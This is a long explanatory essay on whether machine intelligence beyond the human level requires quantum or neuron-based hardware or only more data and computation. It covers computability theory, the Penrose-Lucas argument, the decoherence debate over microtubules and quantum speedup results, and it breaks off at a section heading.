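# Whether Machine Intelligence Beyond the Human Level Needs Quantum or Living Hardware, or Only Data and Scale

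## The question and the three claims inside it

Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on digital chips, which store everything as ones and zeros and process it by fixed rules. For decades some physicists, engineers and philosophers have doubted that such chips can take a machine past human intelligence. Some of them look to quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales, and others to living nerve cells grown on electrodes. Their opponents think the chips are already good enough, and that machines will overtake people once developers give them more data and computation.

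Outside the technical literature, this usually comes up as a single question. ElliotSmith, in *Is quantum computing the key to achieving an AGI?*, asked a physics forum whether "true" artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do whatever a person can) has to wait for quantum computers because ordinary ones lack the power. Peter Chapman, then head of the quantum computing company IonQ, gave a more specific reason in The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020), saying that the brain is electrochemical and that ordinary computers could not simulate the chemistry inside its neurons even after a million years of improvement. Hon Weng Chong runs Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that grows neurons on chips. He told Kahn (2020), in *A startup is building computer chips using human neurons*, that "the only true AGI we know of is biological intelligence", and he and his co-founder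 concluded that human-level intelligence would have to come from human neurons.

The heads of the large AI companies tend to take the other view. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that he still believes the "big blob of compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which is that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, such as raw computation and plentiful, varied data.

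The disagreement involves three claims. The impossibility claim is that no digital computer, however large, could match or exceed human intelligence. Its best-known defender is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from a theorem in logic. The efficiency claim is that digital computers could do it in principle but would need too much time, memory, energy or data. The sufficiency claim is that more data and computation on ordinary digital chips are enough.

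Chapman's remark is an efficiency claim. Chong's sounds like an impossibility claim, although it rests on the fact that one material is known to work, which doesn't show whether others could. People easily confuse the two kinds of claim. In *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that a classical computer, meaning any computer that does not exploit quantum superposition, can simulate a quantum one if it has exponentially more time. So even if the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, that would support only the efficiency claim, not the impossibility claim.

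Factoring shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose a machine is given the product of two large primes, a number 2,048 binary digits long (about 617 decimal digits), and must recover the primes. Any laptop can do this in principle by trying one divisor after another, so an impossibility claim about factoring is false. The efficiency claim looks true. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, estimate that the task would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. They acknowledge that the evidence is about fifty years of failure to find a fast classical method, which falls short of a proof. More chips would barely help, since a million supercomputers would only cut a trillion years to a million.

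Factoring tells us very little about human intelligence because people can't do it either, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. A machine could be very bad at factoring and still outdo every human at everything humans do. For the same reason, Spiropulu and Neven may be right in their main thesis that AI with quantum hardware will have abilities that AI without it can't have, but that would not mean AI without it must remain less capable than people. Chapman's argument has a similar gap, because the computation needed to simulate a neuron's chemistry matters only if a machine has to copy the neuron to get the ability.

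If more data and computation on digital chips carry machines past people at some ability, then the impossibility and efficiency claims are both false for that ability. But refuting those two claims does not establish sufficiency, because a suitable program may exist, and may even run efficiently, without anybody knowing how to find it. "Too much" is also vague. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, each equal gain multiplies the resources required by the same factor, so if one step takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times as much. One person may call that sufficient and another hopelessly inefficient, and they may disagree only about what amount of resources is acceptable.

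### What would count as exceeding people

In the weakest sense, a machine exceeds the human level if it outperforms people at a single task. Digital hardware has already done this. Pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long before the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. A claim that digital hardware can't exceed the human level is therefore worth arguing about only if it concerns something broader than a single task.

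Chong described AGI to Kahn as able to do almost any kind of task as well as a human or better. The neuroscientist Anil Seth sets a higher bar in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He takes AGI to mean matching or exceeding people in at least all the ways in which people are supposed to be intelligent, so a machine with one lasting weakness would fail. In a 2026 Thought Economics interview, *Neurons, Intelligence, and the Biological Computer*, Chong defined intelligence much more broadly, as the ability to improve on some measure through repeated exposure. A cat and a fairly simple learning program both meet that standard, so it is useless for deciding whether a machine has surpassed humans.

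Doing a whole job is a different standard from passing a test, because jobs include much that no test isolates. In his conversation with Patel, Amodei described a series of milestones for software engineering. In the first, models write 90 percent of the lines of code. He said this had already happened at Anthropic by early 2026, and he called it a very weak criterion. Next, models write all the lines, then do 90 percent of the engineer's tasks from end to end (setting up machines, testing features, writing memos), then do all of today's tasks. After that, demand for engineers falls by 90 percent. Patel objected to counting lines because compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all of the software in one sense, and nobody thinks they replaced programmers. Amodei agreed that the milestones are far apart.

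He was also less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, than about code, which people can check by running it. Any result about hardware therefore needs to be tied to a level of ability, since chips that suffice for Go may or may not suffice for a year of an engineer's work.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Writers sometimes use "true" intelligence to mean conscious intelligence without saying so, which changes the subject of the argument. Futurism's *Neuroscientist: Conventional Computers Will Never Be Conscious*, a report on the neuroscientist Christof Koch, begins with artificial general intelligence and says conventional computers will never achieve it, but supports this with a quotation about consciousness. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system does, from consciousness, which concerns whether the system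 feels anything at all.

The dispute is about substrate, the physical material in which something exists or happens. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel note that people make cups from glass or ceramic, and that hard drives store data magnetically, optically or in solid-state circuits, but that nobody could make a cup out of air. In computing, substrate independence is the thesis that an ability depends on the computation and not on the material that carries it out. Since some materials will always be unsuitable, many writers prefer the milder term "substrate flexibility".

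Seth doubts that consciousness is independent of its material in this way. Engineers designed computers to keep software and hardware separate, but he finds no such division in the brain. For instance, some neurons apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste, so an exact silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. He also argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. He thinks the oldest function of these predictions is to keep the body alive, a process that extends to each cell as it rebuilds itself. Experience may therefore be specific to living things. A computer model of these processes would no more be conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet, unless consciousness is itself a computation, which is the point in dispute. Seth concedes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that he has no conclusive argument and that his view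 is a minority one. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts it with the position of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life itself is computational.

Jeremy Pober and Schwitzgebel reply with an argument about alien life. They assume that at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation arise over the history of the observable universe, which is only about one per billion galaxies. Those species probably differ in their basic chemistry, so it would be a suspicious stroke of luck if only the ones made like us were conscious. They accept that a silicon chip probably cannot duplicate a neuron exactly, but think this shows at most that *humanlike* consciousness needs humanlike material. Their argument depends on a guess about alien life and on a default assumption that humans are nothing special, which later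 evidence could overturn. It also does not show that computers can be conscious. Pober would presume that present chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to draw the line at chips.

All this matters much less for intelligence. Seth himself allows that a good enough simulation of intelligence may be intelligence, because intelligence is a matter of doing. A computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. His one reservation is that some abilities of living tissue might never be simulated adequately. That would be a claim about performance, and anyone who makes it has to name the ability and show why ordinary computers can't match it. The following sections cover what systems can do and leave open whether any of them feels anything.

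### Chips, qubits and neurons in a dish

An artificial neural network computes mainly by multiplying and adding. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. They start random. To train the model, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In a further phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the program rewards success and adjusts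 the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely.

Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Developers usually increase the number of training examples in proportion to the number of parameters, so Spiropulu and Neven reckon that the work grows with the square of the model's size. A model with ten times the parameters needs about a hundred times the FLOP. This growth creates demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), digital chips that do many multiplications in parallel. By May 2026 the world's AI computing power equalled about 20 million H100s, a GPU made by Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

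A quantum computer replaces the bit, which is either 0 or 1, with the qubit, which can be in a superposition of both. Two complex numbers called amplitudes describe a qubit's state, and their squared sizes give the chances of reading a 0 or a 1. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is about a million billion for fifty qubits, and one operation can change all of them at once. But measuring fifty qubits yields only fifty ordinary bits and destroys the superposition. A quantum algorithm therefore helps only where someone has found a way to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement. Physical qubits are also prone to errors, so engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Spiropulu and Neven are optimists about quantum AI, but they call the narrow channel for getting data in and out a critical constraint. This is why many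 people expect early quantum computers to suit problems that need a lot of computation but little data, whereas training a language model needs a lot of both.

To compute with living neurons, a system must translate data into signals the cells respond to and translate their firing back into data. Cortical Labs grows neurons from stem cells, or from skin cells it has turned back into stem cells, on a microelectrode array, a dish with tiny electrodes in its floor. The chip Kahn described in 2020 had 22,000 electrodes. They pick up the voltage pulses that neurons fire and can also deliver pulses to them. For the video game Pong, Chong told Thought Economics, the company stimulated different patches of the dish depending on the ball's height relative to the paddle, and varied the pulse rate with the ball's distance. The neurons' firing then acts on the simulated world, and software sends the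 changed situation back to the dish, a loop that TechRadar's *A breakthrough in computing* describes for the company's commercial machine, the CL1. Chong calls this translation the hardest problem in his field and the Pong scheme a brute-force answer to it. An ordinary digital computer handles both the cells' input and their output, so a "biological computer" of this kind is a hybrid.

### Better methods on the same chips

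The choice between new hardware and more scale omits the possibility that the chips are adequate but the training method is wrong. One reply to ElliotSmith made roughly this point, arguing that nobody knows how to build AGI even in principle and that a faster machine would not change that.

Patel put a sharper version to Amodei, paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Something with the core of human learning, he said, would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, computation and custom-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, so perhaps the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that this was puzzling, since models train on trillions of tokens and no human hears trillions of words, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. A child's brain starts with structure that evolution supplied, whereas a model starts from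 random numbers, so its training also has to do part of evolution's work. That would explain why training is so expensive, but it doesn't show that such training will eventually produce a model that can do everything a person can.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a position closer to Sutton's. He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do, and that the field would return to an "age of research" from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Spiropulu and Neven, by contrast, think that mainly faster hardware and larger datasets made the old ideas work, as layers of simple artificial neurons date from the 1950s and backpropagation became standard in the 1980s.

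Separating new methods from scale is harder than either side suggests, because some of the most useful new methods were ways to use more scale. The attention mechanism in today's language models mattered partly because it let developers spread training over many chips at once. Only some of the seven ingredients Amodei lists as important are quantities of data or computation. Another is a training objective that keeps working as the model grows, and two more concern keeping the arithmetic stable. The claim that more data and chips would be enough, with no change to today's algorithms, is stronger than the one he defends.

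## Proofs about what digital computers can compute at all

### Turing's universal machine

The impossibility claim covers every digital computer that anyone could build, so testing it requires a definition that includes them all. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. His imaginary machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Under a typical instruction, a machine in state 5 that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves one square to the right and goes to state 8.

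Each Turing machine does one job, but Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can do the jobs of all the others. A machine's table of instructions is a string of symbols, so it can be written on the universal machine's tape, and the universal machine can look up each instruction and carry it out. Modern computers work on the same principle, with a program in memory, so a phone can compute anything a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time.

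In the 1930s a "computer" was usually a clerk who did sums by rote, and Turing wanted to know what such a clerk could do. The Church-Turing thesis, which he and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, and lets a person with pencil and paper follow it without insight or ingenuity.

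This is a thesis rather than a theorem because "effective" is an informal notion, and a proof would first have to establish that Turing's analysis captures it. Turing thought propaganda suited the thesis better than proof. The evidence for it is still very good. Church's definition, based on repeated substitution of symbols, looked nothing like Turing's, but the two define exactly the same mathematical functions, as do several later definitions.

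No Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose some program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

This limit supports the impossibility claim only if people can do what the machines can't, and there is no sign that they can. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will never stop, and the ideas that settled that one case did not give them a method for every case.

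### From clerks to brains

The Church-Turing thesis does not establish that a computer can simulate a brain. The thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote, and brains may not work by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claim about brains as a separate, empirical one whose truth depends on the laws of physics. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, wrote that the claim followed trivially from Church's thesis.

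Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, set out several physical versions of the thesis. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes. The bold version is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The bold version matters more here because it applies to the brain whether or not the brain is a computer. If it is true, a large enough digital computer could simulate a human brain and give the answers the brain would give, so the impossibility claim is false.

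Simulating a brain "to any accuracy" should be enough, even though voltages in nerve cells seem to vary continuously and no digital computer can store an arbitrary real number exactly. Brains are noisy, so once a simulation's rounding errors are much smaller than the random variation inside the cells, the simulation should differ from the brain no more than the brain would differ from itself on another run.

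Mathematicians have proved versions of the physical thesis, but only from assumptions about physics. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy derived one from postulates that include limits on how much information fits in a given space and how fast it travels. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, extended the result to quantum systems. The proofs are sound, but mathematics cannot show that the universe obeys their postulates. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* notes that the physical thesis has much less support than the original one, and that some who believe it admit they have only a hunch.

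Physicists and philosophers have imagined several ways a physical machine could compute something no digital computer can. One uses a pair of computers near a huge, slowly rotating black hole, where gravity distorts time so much that one computer can run forever while an hour passes for the other. The second computer starts with the answer "never stops." The first runs the program being tested for as long as it takes and sends a signal only if the program stops, in which case the second changes its answer. After an hour the answer is right either way, so the pair has solved the halting problem, which Turing proved no digital computer can solve. Critics object that the signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the receiver, and that an endless computation may need unlimited memory.

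In a less exotic result from 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an uncomputable outcome. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that the starting condition is so contrived that it would hardly arise in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

True randomness might also refute the bold thesis, since no program can generate an endless, truly random sequence. But this would lend little support to the impossibility claim, because many ordinary chips already contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits, and nobody has shown that intelligence needs better random bits.

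Some questions about physical systems are provably undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can tell, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This doesn't refute the bold thesis, because an undecidable question about a system doesn't make the system impossible to simulate. A computer can run any program for as many steps as anyone likes, even though no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

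Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the physical theses is true. The impossibility claim therefore remains logically possible, but none of these counterexamples involves anything researchers have observed in a brain.

### Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one

Quantum computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, and the proof is a procedure that any programmer can follow. Many people nevertheless think quantum computers have already passed Turing's limit, and the opening summary of the World Economic Forum's *A computer scientist explains why AI has its limits* (2023) wrongly says that quantum computing will take computation "beyond the algorithms of a Turing machine".

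The simulating program keeps a list of the 2ⁿ amplitudes that describe *n* qubits, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones. When the quantum computer operates on one qubit, the program pairs the strings that differ only in that qubit's digit and replaces each pair of amplitudes with two weighted sums of them. A common operation turns the pair (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. To simulate a measurement, the program picks a string at random, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

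This is easy to do by hand for a single qubit. A qubit that is certain to read 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). The operation above turns them into about (0.71, 0.71), so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal chances. If nobody measures the qubit and the same operation runs again, the amplitudes return to (1, 0) and the qubit is again certain to read 0. This happens because the two contributions to the second amplitude cancel. Quantum algorithms exploit this cancellation, called interference, and the program has reproduced it with addition, subtraction and division. The programmer can make the rounding errors as small as necessary by keeping more digits.

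The list soon becomes too long to store, because its length doubles with every added qubit. Twenty qubits need about a million numbers, which take up roughly 17 megabytes at 16 bytes each and fit on any phone. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵ numbers, or 18 petabytes, enough to fill some 900 hard drives of 20 terabytes. Three hundred qubits need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

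A classical computer can in principle simulate even 300 qubits. It can calculate one amplitude at a time by adding up the contributions of all the sequences of intermediate states that lead to it, discarding each contribution once it is added. This takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. The difference between quantum and classical computers is therefore in the time and memory they need. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) likewise concludes that the standard theoretical model of a quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine, but potentially faster.

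Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, examine how the belief that quantum computers can compute things digital computers can't has fed predictions that quantum computers will set off an explosion of machine intelligence. The belief arises because a qubit's amplitudes can vary continuously, so on paper one qubit can hold infinite information, and several theorists have proposed ways of using this to compute the uncomputable. But Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than one bit from a qubit, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much information any finite region of space can contain. Such proposals generally depend on something infinite, such as endless memory or perfectly precise measurement, that physics doesn't seem to provide.

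So quantum computers can't compute anything beyond Turing's limit, and Grabowska and Gunia find no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects. They also argue that quantum technology offers no clear path to superintelligence. Computability theory can't support that claim, because a machine within Turing's limit might still be far more intelligent than any person, and a faster machine might reach that level sooner. At one point they confuse computability with speed. They write that factoring was impossible in finite time before Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for it in 1994, but classical factoring always finishes, although it is slow.

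### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Roger Penrose's case for the impossibility claim starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check every proof. Gödel found a way to code proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs became statements of arithmetic. He then showed how to construct, for any system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its denial, then F can't prove G, so G is true.

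The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

1. Suppose some program captures everything that human mathematicians can establish. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly those statements.
2. The mathematicians' reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
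3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. They can therefore establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition. No program captures human mathematical ability.

Step 3 is solid mathematics, but the argument is weak at step 4. Gödel's reasoning proves only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G itself is true, the mathematicians have to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

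F is a complete description of everything human mathematical thought can achieve. It may be as complicated as the brain itself, and people might not recognise it if they saw it, so mathematicians' confidence that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent need not extend to F. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they should be unable to prove that their own reasoning is consistent, and that seems to be the case.

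Step 2 is doubtful too, because mathematicians make mistakes. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed Gottlob Frege that the axioms of Frege's logical foundation for arithmetic led to a contradiction. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained an error that no one noticed for eleven years. Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems, so it does not limit a machine that is as fallible as people are. Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that such theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes.

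Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their errors, and that his argument was about what they can see to be unassailably true after careful thought. But programs can also correct errors, and a person's feeling that something is unassailable doesn't prove that it is. In *Shadows of the Mind* he offered a second version of the argument, in which a mathematician assumes "I am F" and derives a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming one knows one's own reasoning to be sound already produces a contradiction, whether or not a program does the reasoning. If he is right, the contradiction doesn't show that the mathematician isn't a program.

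These replies show that Gödel's theorem doesn't prove the mind uncomputable, which leaves the impossibility claim without its best-known proof, but they don't show that the mind is computable. If people did have a mathematical ability that no digital machine could match, one would expect to see it in research mathematics, where AI systems on ordinary chips proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

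### Quantum states in the brain

Penrose concluded that if human understanding is uncomputable and the brain produces it, then something uncomputable must happen in the brain. Current quantum mechanics doesn't provide such a process, since classical computers can simulate it. Penrose therefore proposed new physics, in which gravity makes a superposition collapse by itself and the outcome is uncomputable.

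The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might take place in microtubules, hollow cylinders inside cells that serve as scaffolding and as tracks for transport. They are about 25 nanometres across, and their walls are made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulin molecules exist in superpositions of different shapes and perform a quantum computation until gravity collapses the superpositions. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of conscious experience.

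The superposition lasts for *t* = ħ/*E*, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy it would take to pull the superposed masses apart. More tubulin means a larger *E* and an earlier collapse. Ma and Wang (2026) recount in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that Hameroff and Penrose originally chose 25 milliseconds for *t* to match the brain's 40-hertz electrical rhythm. That duration requires about 20 billion tubulins, or a few thousand neurons' worth.

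A superposition survives only while it is isolated from its surroundings, and a brain is warm, wet and crowded. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long one could last there. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell, some 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that bounces off one of those ions takes a different path depending on where the ion was, and a single such collision destroys the superposition. With a million ions to hit, the first collision happens in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered the electrical pull of nearby ions and got about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Events that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule superpositions would vanish at least ten billion times too soon.

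Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had calculated the wrong thing. They agreed that a superposition of firing and resting neurons is unlikely, but said that no current quantum theory of the brain needs one. For microtubules, Tegmark had assumed that the superposed positions are 24 nanometres apart, whereas in Orch OR atomic nuclei shift by about their own width, some ten million times less. Tegmark's formula also implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, but experiments show the reverse.

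After correcting the distance and the treatment of electric charge, Hagan and colleagues obtained an estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's figure, but still ten to ten thousand times shorter than the timescale of thought. To close the gap, they also assumed that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around microtubules ordered, somewhat as power keeps a laser going, and that a gel of another protein extends the ordered region. These assumptions raise the estimate to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether such regions exist in living neurons.

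Researchers outside the dispute have not settled it. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, the loss of superposition, but thought Tegmark went too far in ruling out every quantum account of the brain.

Experiments have since made the subject less speculative, though they leave the main question open. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) reports that his laboratory gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness, by nearly two standard deviations. Ma and Wang cite broadly similar results in mice. This suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. It doesn't show that a quantum state is involved, since a drug that alters a cell's scaffolding and transport could plausibly change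 an anaesthetic's effect without one. Wiest argues that the evidence goes against one such explanation, which involves signalling between neurons.

Other teams have looked for quantum effects in microtubules outside the brain. Units of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules absorb ultraviolet light and emit it cooperatively, even at room temperature. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, in which light energy travelled an average of 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate cut this to 5.8 and 5.6 nanometres, respectively. These changes are modest, and the distances are shorter than a single tubulin pair (about 8 nanometres), whereas Orch OR needs a coordinated state across thousands of neurons.

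Researchers using an unusual kind of brain scan on living people reported signs of quantum entanglement that varied with wakefulness and short-term memory, but a critic has disputed that the signal shows entanglement. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, concludes that long-lived quantum states in microtubules at body temperature still lack empirical support and that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing there in a living organism. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, from October 2026, still called for a direct measurement and proposed testing whether clinical doses of anaesthetics reversibly weaken the cooperative light emission in proportion to the dose.

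The decoherence dispute has limited bearing on the impossibility claim, because even a brain with working quantum computers would support only the efficiency claim. The impossibility claim also requires the collapse to be uncomputable, and none of these experiments tests whether it is.

### What would revive the impossibility claim

It could be revived only if physicists found a process that no algorithm can simulate to the necessary accuracy, neuroscientists found that process in the brain, and someone showed that the brain uses it to get answers. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that an uncomputable process counts against the modest thesis only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values they want, and that the proposed counterexamples haven't met that test. Likewise, an uncomputable process in a neuron, however important for physics,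 would be irrelevant to intelligence if it had no effect on what the person said or did.

Even then, digital computers might reach the same abilities by another route, as they did in chess. For tasks with a length limit, such a route always exists in principle. For example, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible typed conversations of at most 10,000 characters, if each character is one of 100. Because that number is finite, there is a finite table that lists a good human reply at every point in every conversation, and a computer that looked up its replies in the table would converse as well as the human. Uncomputable physics in the brain could mean that no single program handles conversations of every length, but it couldn't rule out a table for conversations short enough to fit into a human life. Nobody could ever build the table or fill it in, but that is a practical limit, not a limit on what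 digital computers can compute.

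## Proofs about where quantum computers save time or memory

A digital computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, so the case for quantum hardware has to rest on efficiency. Theorists have proved that quantum computers save an enormous amount of work on some tasks and very little on others. These proofs support that case only if, to surpass human intelligence, a machine must do one of the tasks with enormous savings.

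### Counting reads of the input

Most of these proofs count how often a computer reads its input, because nobody knows how to prove much about total running time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (2022) that theorists can almost never show that a practical problem needs many steps, even on a classical computer. For instance, a proof that factoring is slow on every digital computer would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

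Theorists therefore work with a simpler "query model". Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box. A quantum query acts on a superposition of many boxes at once but doesn't reveal their contents, so the algorithm has to combine the effects of its queries to determine some property of the whole row. Theorists count only the queries and ignore the computing between them.

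In this model, theorists can often prove exactly how many queries each kind of machine needs. But real problems rarely come as closed boxes. A program usually generates the contents, and a classical algorithm might analyze that program instead of opening the boxes one by one.

### Hidden periods and unordered lists

Shor's algorithm saves an enormous amount of time by turning factoring into a search for the period of a sequence. To factor 15, the algorithm can take the powers of 7 and keep only their remainders after division by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four terms. The term half a period along is 4, and subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the two results usually share factors with the number being factored, and a quick classical calculation extracts them.

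The hard part is finding the period, which can be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer computes the sequence's values at a huge number of positions in superposition. Suppose it then measures the value and gets 13. This leaves a superposition of the positions where 13 occurs, which are 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Measuring the position now would give one of these at random, which wouldn't reveal the period, so the algorithm first applies the quantum Fourier transform. The transform makes the contributions of evenly spaced positions reinforce one another at a few outcomes related to the period and cancel at the rest. A few runs are usually enough to work out the period.

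This works only because the positions are evenly spaced. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) calls such problems "structured" because they come with a promise that the input follows a strict pattern. Very few inputs do; among strings of 1,000 bits, only one in 2⁹⁵⁰ repeats every 50 bits. With such promises, a classical computer may need about √*N* reads of a sequence of length *N*, while a quantum computer needs little more than log *N*. For a trillion entries, that is around a million reads versus a few hundred.

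Lov Grover's search algorithm needs no pattern, but its speedup is much smaller. It looks for one marked item in an unordered list of *N* items, each of which starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N*. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which at first adds about 2/√*N* to the marked one. That amplitude has to grow to nearly 1, so the search takes roughly √*N* rounds. For a million items it takes about 800 rounds, whereas a classical search checks half a million items on average. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. For some unstructured questions, even a square-root speedup is impossible. For example, a quantum computer can at best halve the number of reads needed to find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

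A square-root speedup also helps less in practice than in theory. Aaronson expects quantum computers to take a very long time to benefit from one, if they ever do, because error correction adds so much overhead to each step. If a step took a million times as long as on a classical chip, Grover's algorithm would catch up with a single chip only on lists of about a trillion items. A million chips working in parallel would stay ahead on lists of up to about 10²⁴ items.

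Grover's limit matters for machine intelligence because trying every possible plan or proof is an unordered search, unless someone finds a pattern among the candidates. If each step in a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, Grover's algorithm lets a machine plan twice as many steps ahead with the same number of trials. That is useful, but it probably wouldn't determine whether a machine can surpass people.

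Aaronson's list of exponential quantum speedups that seem real after three decades of research is short. It contains factoring and related problems in number theory and group theory, simulating physics and chemistry, and a few specialised problems, such as estimating a quantity that mathematicians use to tell knots apart. People are hardly better at the other problems on the list than they are at factoring.

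### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

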